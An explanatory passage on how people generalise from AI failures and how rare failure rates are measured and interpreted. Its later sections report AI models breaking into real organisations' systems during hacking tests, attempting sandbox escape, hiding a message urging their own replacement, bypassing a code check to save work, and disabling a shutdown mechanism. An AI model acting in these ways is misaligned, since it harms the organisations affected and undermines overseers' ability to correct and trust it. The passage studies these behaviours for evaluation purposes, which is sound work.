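A failure can also damage trust in systems that were not involved. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, and tested it in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In one, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care fell from 56 to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

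People who worked or had trained in technology gave almost the same ratings when they read a similar story. In another study, people's scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms did not predict how far they generalised.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this transference to a belief that algorithms are more alike than human officials are. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this work at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for people, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the transference. In a further study, the researchers changed this belief by telling participants that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. Participants who were told this expected the second algorithm to fail about as often as the second person. The effect also disappeared when the second algorithm only advised an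 official who made the final decision.

These studies all compared an algorithm's failure with a person's, and none included people who had read about no failure. Part of the difference might therefore reflect what people already thought of algorithms. The study that described the algorithms as varied is the best evidence against this explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite that description.

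Transference can have harmful practical effects. In one study, parents and people expecting a child read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person. When their own state used the same kind of decision maker, those who read about the algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for family benefits than those who read about the person's.

Generalising from one AI system's failure to others is sometimes reasonable. A failure in one product is evidence about another that runs on the same language model, but two systems that different contractors built for different states may share very little. Someone who reads that a coding assistant deleted something it shouldn't have therefore needs to know which model and harness it used before deciding whether to worry about her own.

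The failures in those studies were errors. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied what happens after deliberate wrongdoing. Some people read about an assistant that knowingly installed malicious software on its company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupted its colleagues' work. Other people read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and did its job. The assistant was a chatbot for some groups and a human for others.

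In the first study, 720 people answered questions about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about AIs and humans in general. The table gives their average rating of how likely the group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | After ordinary work | After sabotage by one member |
|---|---|---|
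| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, blame spread to both the AI and human groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. In the second, it spread to AIs but not to humans, which Manoli and colleagues describe as a double standard. Ratings of AI groups rose by about the same amount in both studies. The difference appeared in the second because people were willing to judge all human personal assistants by one saboteur, but not all of humanity.

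Even after the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. Most people have met many humans, good and bad, so one more bad one should hardly change their opinion of humanity. They have had much less experience of AI systems, so one case can reasonably count for more. The second study also changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them stopped the blame from spreading among humans.

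People judged the individual saboteurs differently from the groups they belonged to. After the sabotage in the first study, they rated the human assistant at 5.30 for immorality and the chatbot at 4.53. Manoli and colleagues write that the chatbot was judged more harshly, but these averages show the opposite. People also judged the human more harshly in the second study. They apparently held the human more responsible as an individual, but judged a wider group by what the AI did.

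Other research on blame is divided. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Hong in which 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, especially if the victim died. They also describe one by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a harmful decision. Perhaps people hold a human responsible when they can find one. In any case, an evaluator can't infer how much people will rely on a system from how much they blame it.

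### What users remember and why they stay

Researchers usually choose the failures that people see in experiments. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) instead asked people about failures they had encountered in their own work. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted the complaints about agents into 23 kinds, such as ignoring an instruction, reporting work the agent had not done, or taking a serious step without asking. Then 73 experienced users each read descriptions of five of these kinds and said whether they had encountered them, giving 365 sets of ratings.

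The researchers first asked 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant type, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. After participants read concrete examples, each of the 23 kinds was one that at least one person reported having encountered. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had encountered it.

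How often people recalled a kind of failure and how often Reddit users complained about it were both almost unrelated to how many people had experienced it. An evaluator who interviews users or counts forum complaints could therefore badly misjudge which failures are common. Examples help people remember failures, but they might also lead some to report ones they only half recognise.

People thought the failures they rated as more severe were also the hardest to notice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on users to report serious cases. People who had encountered a kind of failure thought it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Users may learn from experience what to look for. But people who encounter a failure without noticing it will report that they have never encountered it, so the group who report encountering it is bound to include more people who found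 it easy to spot. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how people keep using AI after it fails. It draws on interviews conducted in 2025 with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many had kept using AI after errors that mattered. Rhonda, a business owner, had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had helped her greatly in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult.

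Other users gave different reasons. Sal, a medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure while giving him investment advice, said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Teddy, a salesman, accepted a small chance of error if a wrong answer would do little damage. When ChatGPT got stuck on one of his tasks, he moved it to DeepSeek, a rival chatbot, so one system's failure evidently didn't make him distrust them all. Lila blamed herself for the hours she lost redrafting emails with a chatbot.

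Beacock and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or for a research firm on the project, conclude that feeling able to do more can affect how people use AI more than errors do. They argue that theories in which users trust AI when it performs well and withdraw that trust when it fails no longer explain this behaviour well.

A simpler explanation is that the people put off by failures had already stopped using AI. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a folder for each of 100 people, and 60 of them stop using it. A researcher who later recruits daily users can recruit only from the other 40, and will find that everyone in the sample who lost a folder kept using the assistant. Beacock and colleagues recruited only active daily users as their main participants. They also report the pattern specifically among those who felt that AI had increased what they could do, who had the most reason to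 keep using it. Mittal and colleagues' participants were also frequent users, averaging 4.7 out of 5 for how often they used agents.

The interviews show that some people stay after serious failures, and why they think they did, but not how many leave. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the parenting chatbot is better evidence on that point, because the errors each parent saw were chosen at random. The stranger errors put some parents off. Unlike Rhonda, though, those parents had not yet gained anything from their chatbot. Both explanations could therefore be partly right, if failures drive away new users while people who already depend on a system put up with them.

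To find out, researchers would have to follow new users from their first day and keep in touch with those who quit. They would also need to ask about trust and use separately, because someone can use a chatbot daily without trusting it, as Sal did.

### Failures far more common than one in 100,000

In nearly all this research, the system failed often or the researchers gave no failure rate at all.

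| Research | How often the system failed | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues | In several studies, most of the agent's decisions were wrong | Mostly the general public, with one group from technology |
| Anthis and colleagues | 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks | American adults |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | 18% of mathematics problems | Lay participants, and parents in the chatbot study |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Two long swerves in a 15-minute drive | 40 licensed drivers |
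| Manoli and colleagues | One act of sabotage, with no rate | American adults |

The lowest error rate that Anthis and colleagues tested is 10,000 times that of the careful assistant that makes one bad deletion in 100,000 tasks, so their results don't show how people would react to that assistant's failures. People might disregard a failure so rare, or they might react to the story and ignore the rate, as many readers of short descriptions do. Their reaction may also depend on whether they read about the failure or use the system over time.

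These experiments also don't show how auditors, regulators or a developer's own testers would react. The technology workers in Longoni and colleagues' research generalised from one failure about as much as everyone else, so technical knowledge alone may not prevent this. But professional evaluators can usually ask for more evidence and may have to defend their verdicts, whereas the participants in these experiments had to answer from what the researchers gave them, often within minutes.

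Researchers could test this directly by giving professional evaluators the same transcript of a bad deletion and telling half of them that it came from a random sample of 1,000 sessions and the other half that it was picked from a million. With the failure rates used earlier, the first group should become much more suspicious of the assistant, while the second should hardly change its opinion. If both groups gave similar answers, they would be judging the transcript and ignoring how it was found.

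## How the rate of a rare failure is measured

To test a claim that its coding assistant makes only one bad deletion in 100,000 tasks, a developer can run the assistant on many tasks and count the bad deletions. The count will often be zero, which is easy to misread because a small number of tests will usually miss a rare failure.

### What a clean record rules out

If an assistant fails at a rate p, and each task is an independent chance to fail, the probability that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures can work out the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

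(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If testers run n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996.) Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 clean tasks, testers can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 clean tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean the 100 bad deletions a day mentioned earlier. To show that the assistant makes no more than one bad deletion a day, testers would need 30 million clean tasks, or three days of the product's entire traffic.

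The true rate may be far below the bound. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. The probability that this particular assistant's rate is below the bound also depends on the evaluator's prior. For example, the evaluator who began with a 5% chance that her assistant was the reckless kind would lower that to about 0.3% after 3,000 clean tasks. If testers find failures, the bound rises to about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two.

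All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. If testers run 300 different tasks ten times each, and failures depend mainly on the task, the bound is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 1,000. The figures also assume that somebody notices every failure. A reviewer who catches half of the bad deletions needs twice as many tasks with no observed failure to reach the same bound.

Imperfect detection can greatly raise the upper bound on a failure's rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet listed. The audit found none. By the 3/n rule, that would rule out rates above about 1 in 233,000. But the researchers assumed they would be sure to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten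 times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raised the bound to about 1 in 35,000.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

The most doubtful assumption is usually that test tasks resemble real ones. If every test machine has plenty of free disk space, even 300,000 tasks without a failure are no evidence of what the assistant does when the disk is full. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test they tried, and mislabelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests.

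The researchers instead simulate a product's use before its release. They take a random sample of real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts the misbehaviour in those replies. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5-series models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual test 7 times. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no better on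 average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

Coding assistants are harder to simulate because the result of a command depends on the files and services around it. Running an unreleased model's commands on live systems could cause the losses that the testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model make up the output of each command, using a copy of the code and records of earlier sessions. A third model did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones.

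Even realistic tests are likely to miss failures that are too rare for the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even if none does during testing. A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a row may still answer some of them if testers send each one many more times. One request might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, and another once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this rate the request's elicitation probability.

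When a product goes on sale, users send far more requests than the testers did, and some will be riskier than any the testers tried. The method estimates how much riskier, in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
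4. To forecast for n requests, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). This is roughly the elicitation probability of the riskiest request among n.

(The paper's formula for the fourth step has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its own equation for the line.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive argument for expecting this pattern, then rely on experiments to show that it often holds.

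Suppose that testers try 1,000 requests. The riskiest produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, and the tenth riskiest once in 10,000. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

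Testers who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would very probably have seen no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, a million users' requests would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 18 tries.

Researchers can also use the scores to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each request once. This chance can be high even if no single request is very risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

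### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a model to write 100,000 requests about each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the largest forecast was for a set 900 times the size of its sample. Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of answers.

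The researchers also tested whether a developer's standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, could lead it to choose misaligned actions. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, give it more power or keep it from being switched off.

The table shows the average errors as multiples of the true figure, converted from the original logarithmic scale. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

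| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest dangerous request | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of dangerous requests above a chosen risk level | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 12,600 times |

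The method is clearly better than the simpler one, but some of its errors are large. With a typical error of a factor of 47, the true figure behind a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could easily be 1 in 200 or 1 in 470,000. The forecasts for the riskiest dangerous request were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

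In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts depend on only ten test requests, so a few unusual ones can change them considerably. Even the ten riskiest may not be extreme enough to show how the tail behaves. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. A line can't be fitted to requests that never produce the behaviour, so when fewer than ten requests on a topic had produced it in 100 tries each, the researchers had to generate 500 answers to each request.

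They also didn't test the method on a real product's traffic. They argue that forecasting for billions of requests would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold jump, and the straight line might not continue that far. The 3/n bound doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, but lowering it requires more tests.

Later researchers have worked on measuring rare behaviour more precisely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a single rare event and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites those forecasts as one reason to study severe behaviour that is too rare to sample directly. Its method estimates how often prompts of a given kind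 cause such behaviour and identifies the riskiest prompts. The researchers tested it on 12 models by searching for prompts that make a model use excessive computing resources.

Other researchers have focused on finding examples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how common a rare event is from exploring what it looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of finding likely transcripts of a rare behaviour without generating huge numbers of ordinary ones.

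Testers who deliberately look for failures can still estimate an everyday rate if they correct for how they searched. Suppose the disk is full in 1% of real tasks, but testers run 50,000 tasks with a full disk and 50,000 without. They find 50 bad deletions, all with a full disk, so the raw rate is 1 in 2,000. The rate with a full disk is 1 in 1,000, but only 1% of real tasks have a full disk, so in everyday use a full disk would cause one bad deletion in 100,000 tasks. However, finding no failures in the 50,000 tasks without a full disk doesn't rule out a rate as high as 1 in 17,000 for such tasks, so the corrected estimate is reliable only if the testers guessed correctly where the failures are.

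### The same failures with different denominators

A search by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how much a failure rate can depend on what the evaluator counts. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden text. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

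Anthropic found three of the incidents in July 2026 by scanning transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It scanned 141,006 transcripts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, it discovered some that the July scan had left out. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had been missed because its transcript was never scanned, not because anyone had misjudged it.

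Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is a weak check on the search. A search that catches 47% of incidents like these would still have a 5% chance of catching all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

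To study the behaviour, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The figures for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the July scan (3 in 141,006) | 1 in 47,000 |
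| Incidents in the wider search (4 in 481 million) | 1 in 120 million |
| Separate runs in those four incidents (7 in 481 million) | 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated runs in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action | 82% |

The two rows for the wider search differ because one incident involved four runs that all attacked the same company. Neither rate is a good guide to what Claude does when it has a hacking task and an open connection, since most of the 481 million transcripts probably had no such task or connection. The transcripts also came from many models. To find the rate for situations like those in the incidents, an evaluator would need to know how many sessions had both an open connection and a task the model couldn't finish legitimately.

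The 82% has the opposite problem, because it applies only to a situation that Anthropic built to be difficult. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The simulation also counted more kinds of harm than the search did, including faking an identity and deceiving a person. The models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake.

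The overall and conditional rates are connected by a simple formula:

overall rate = how often the situation arises × failure rate in that situation

If failures happen in several situations, the overall rate is the sum of each situation's frequency multiplied by the failure rate in that situation. If one session in a million resembled the simulated exercise, and the simulated failure rates held in real use, then in 10 million sessions a day Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about eight times and Opus 5 about three times. If one session in 10,000 resembled the exercise, they would do so about 820 and 310 times a day. Anthropic's tests can help to estimate the failure rate in a situation, but they don't measure how often the situation arises in real use.

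Even the conditional rates vary greatly with the situation. Anthropic ran two more simulations. In one, a model could finish an ordinary coding or data task only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. The other was based on the attack on Hugging Face.

| Simulated behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
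| Attempt to get out of the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who saw only the last row would think the three models were equally safe. A model with zero observed failures could also still have a failure rate above zero. If it had 50 runs, for example, seeing no failures would rule out only rates above about 6%.

### What a published rate should include

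A report should give the numbers of failures and opportunities and define what counted as each. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in one session, but that session counts as one transcript, just as a short exchange does. If an assistant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm with each action, its chance of doing harm at least once is about 1 in 10,000 in a session of ten actions and about 1 in 50 in a session of 2,000.

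The report should explain how the testers found the failures, because this determines what a reader can infer from them and how many the testers may have missed. Testers can measure the misses by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewers find. The report should also list the kinds of transcript that the search left out, because even a better reviewer could not find failures in those. The July scan missed Anthropic's fourth incident for this reason.

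The rate also depends on the exact model version. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Rates can also change after a model is released. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, they varied more during one model's release than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. A report should therefore give the dates it covers.

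For the coding assistant, a useful report might say that reviewers checked 400,000 randomly chosen sessions with one version in March and found four bad deletions, all in the 4,000 sessions where the disk was full. It would add that the reviewers had caught 90 of 100 planted deletions. The overall rate is then about 1 in 100,000, with an upper bound of about 1 in 44,000 before any allowance for missed cases. A developer could use the overall rate to predict how many users will lose files, but a user whose disk is nearly always full should plan for about 1 in 1,000.

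## How tests on the model separate a bad act from a bad disposition

Researchers can put a model back in the situation where it misbehaved, change one detail and run it again as often as they like, which nobody can do with an employee. Yet much of the best-known evidence that AI systems misbehave deliberately has come from striking single cases.

### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want the system to have. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers recorded such feats without asking how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance.

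The psychologist Herbert Terrace had been just as hopeful about his own chimpanzee, Nim. But he recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim to make the right ones. One of Nim's "sentences" consisted of 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a story about GPT-4, which reportedly pretended to be blind to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

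Summerfield and colleagues also object to studies without a proper comparison. One study counted how often models cheated at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. They do accept the finding for OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. In other studies, a model had to finish a set of tasks but also let itself be shut down, and it sometimes put the tasks first. A model might waver in much the same way, without anyone calling it dangerous, if it were told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better.

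Their last complaint is that words such as "pretending" and "willing" assume the motive that a study is supposed to establish. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor would hurt anyone offstage.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes are useful for pointing out risks, but say anecdotes can't show a tendency. If a tennis player calls a good serve out, his opponent needs to see more of his calls to know whether he cheats or made a mistake. The researchers want better evidence because they take seriously the possibility that AI systems scheme.

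### Twelve changes to a model's situation

Other researchers at the institute took up this criticism in a much larger experiment, reported in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something that people there would not want. In one, an assistant that chose messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter could block a security alert about AI. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" because "misaligned" would imply a motive they hadn't established.

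They then varied 12 features of each situation, except in a few cases where a feature didn't fit. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system pursuing a goal of its own.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding acts people wouldn't want |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act alone or to consult people |
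| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether someone will review its actions | How much irrelevant material it sees |
| Whether the unsanctioned act would work | The date |
| Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | The label it puts on its reasoning |

For each run, the researchers set every factor at random, independently of the others. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. This method is close to Kelley's covariation test, except that the researchers vary the factors at random instead of relying on whatever variation an observer happens to see.

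To estimate each factor's effect, they used logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes that either happen or don't:

odds of an unsanctioned act = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting odds for a particular model in a particular workplace, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. Because the contributions are added inside the exponential, changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles the rate of a rare act, taking 1% to about 2%. It takes a rate of 33% to 50%, and a rate of 96% to 98%. Two such changes together multiply the odds by 4, taking a rate of 1% to 3.9%.

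Odds ratios make it easier to compare models that misbehave at very different rates. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by about 1.2.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, reports that the strategic factors with the largest effects were giving the model a goal and giving it a goal that conflicted with people's goals. Each multiplied the rate of unsanctioned acts by roughly 1.5. When these factors had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular workplace, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time, which is hard to explain as a quirk of one scenario.

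Instructions to avoid unwanted acts, or to consult people, also had large effects, but whether the unsanctioned act would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, although the hints about whether an act would work were subtle and the models may have missed them.

### What "about half" means

Across models, strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the change in behaviour that the 12 factors could explain. This figure comes from measuring how much the regression's predictions improved when it included the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors, or both.

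Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the predictions by 60 points, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. Because the two groups overlap, the strategic factors add 60 points if they are included first but only 50 if they are included second. The researchers divide the average of these, 55, by the total of 100, which gives a strategic share of 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the actual share was between 30% and 70%.

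The share depends on which factors the researchers chose. If they had left out the instructions about consulting people, the non-strategic factors alone might have gained only 20 points and all the factors together 75. The strategic share would then be 77%, even though the models had behaved the same way. It also depends on how forcefully the researchers presented each factor. They described conflicts of goals in several paragraphs but often only hinted at whether an act would work. The institute's summary calls the difference between the two groups "somewhat arbitrary" for this reason and recommends looking at the individual factors.

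The researchers repeated some runs to see how much of the variation any formula could predict. The 12 factors often explained only a small part of it, so "half" does not mean half of all misbehaviour.

The summary and the paper also differ in tone. The summary says the results support the view that earlier one-off cases partly indicate "genuine misalignment in these situations". The paper says the study provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about motive, and one of its results shows why. Claude models from the 4.5 series reacted especially strongly to conflicting goals in a scenario where a user asked for an urgent email about buying computer chips. They often didn't send it, but the transcripts showed them asking the user for clarification first. A conscientious assistant might do the same if it noticed that the people involved disagreed.

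The behaviour was so rare that the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned acts in the first versions of the scenarios, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. This method can lead testers to mistake the cause of an act. Suppose they keep rewording a task with a full disk until the coding assistant deletes a folder, then free up some disk space and find that the deletions stop. They might blame the full disk, but they tuned the wording to that exact version of the task, and almost any other change might have stopped the deletions too.

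Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their changes on randomly chosen models and settings to reduce the risk of tuning a scenario to the condition they expected to matter. This makes the comparisons between factors more trustworthy. But the scenarios still aren't typical of ordinary work, so we can infer almost nothing about everyday use from the overall rate of unsanctioned acts, which was 21% of runs.

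### Mistake or misalignment

A study of many models can show what tends to change their behaviour, but an evaluator with one alarming transcript wants to know why that particular model acted as it did. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a method for finding out, which its researchers also call model forensics. In their post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, they explain that they are trying to distinguish mistakes, where the system caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the system knew that the act violated what the user intended and went ahead anyway.

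How a developer should respond to a bad act depends on why the model did it. If a model deleted the code that monitors it to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval might be enough, but a model that was trying to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

Investigators first read the model's chain of thought in many runs, looking for possible explanations of the bad act. This reasoning may leave out what caused the act, so they then work out what each explanation predicts and test those predictions by changing the prompt, the files or the tools. Because nobody can check the true motive directly, they rely on several independent tests that agree.

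One case involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to add an automatic check to a code library for errors in how the code labels its data, then save its work. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the model from saving. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

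The model often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. This suggested laziness, which the researchers define as a tendency to choose the option that takes less effort. If that was the cause, the model should take the shortcut less often when there was less to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly.

The researchers also tested whether the model had misunderstood the task. If it had thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes have said that someone else in the same position shouldn't fix them either. It never did when asked, so the shortcut was intentional in the sense that the model wasn't simply misreading its instructions.

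The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They reasoned that a model with something to hide would avoid scrutiny, so they let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss any shortcut, and a broad one that would reveal it. The model was no more likely to choose the narrow review after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors properly.

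The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They are cautious about the second conclusion because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. If the test exposes a knowing violation only 30% of the time and never wrongly suggests one, a pass should lower a 50% chance of misalignment only to 41%.

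The case also doesn't fit neatly into either category. The model seems to have known what it should do, so "mistake" is the wrong word for the shortcut. But it sometimes reasoned that its own approach was more proper than the user's, so it may have convinced itself that the user would not mind. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, knowing that it takes shortcuts on long tasks may be more useful than either label.

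The same method would work for the deleted folder. If the coding assistant deletes carelessly whenever it needs space, it should delete less as testers free up more of the disk. If it misread a path, renaming the folders should reduce the deletions, but freeing up space should not. If the harness dropped the user's instructions, restoring them should stop the deletions. Testers would need to have saved the files as well as the transcript, because they can't recreate the situation from the conversation alone.

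### Cases where the first explanation was wrong

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten kinds of worrying behaviour that turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The models stopped resisting when the instructions said that the shutdown took priority.

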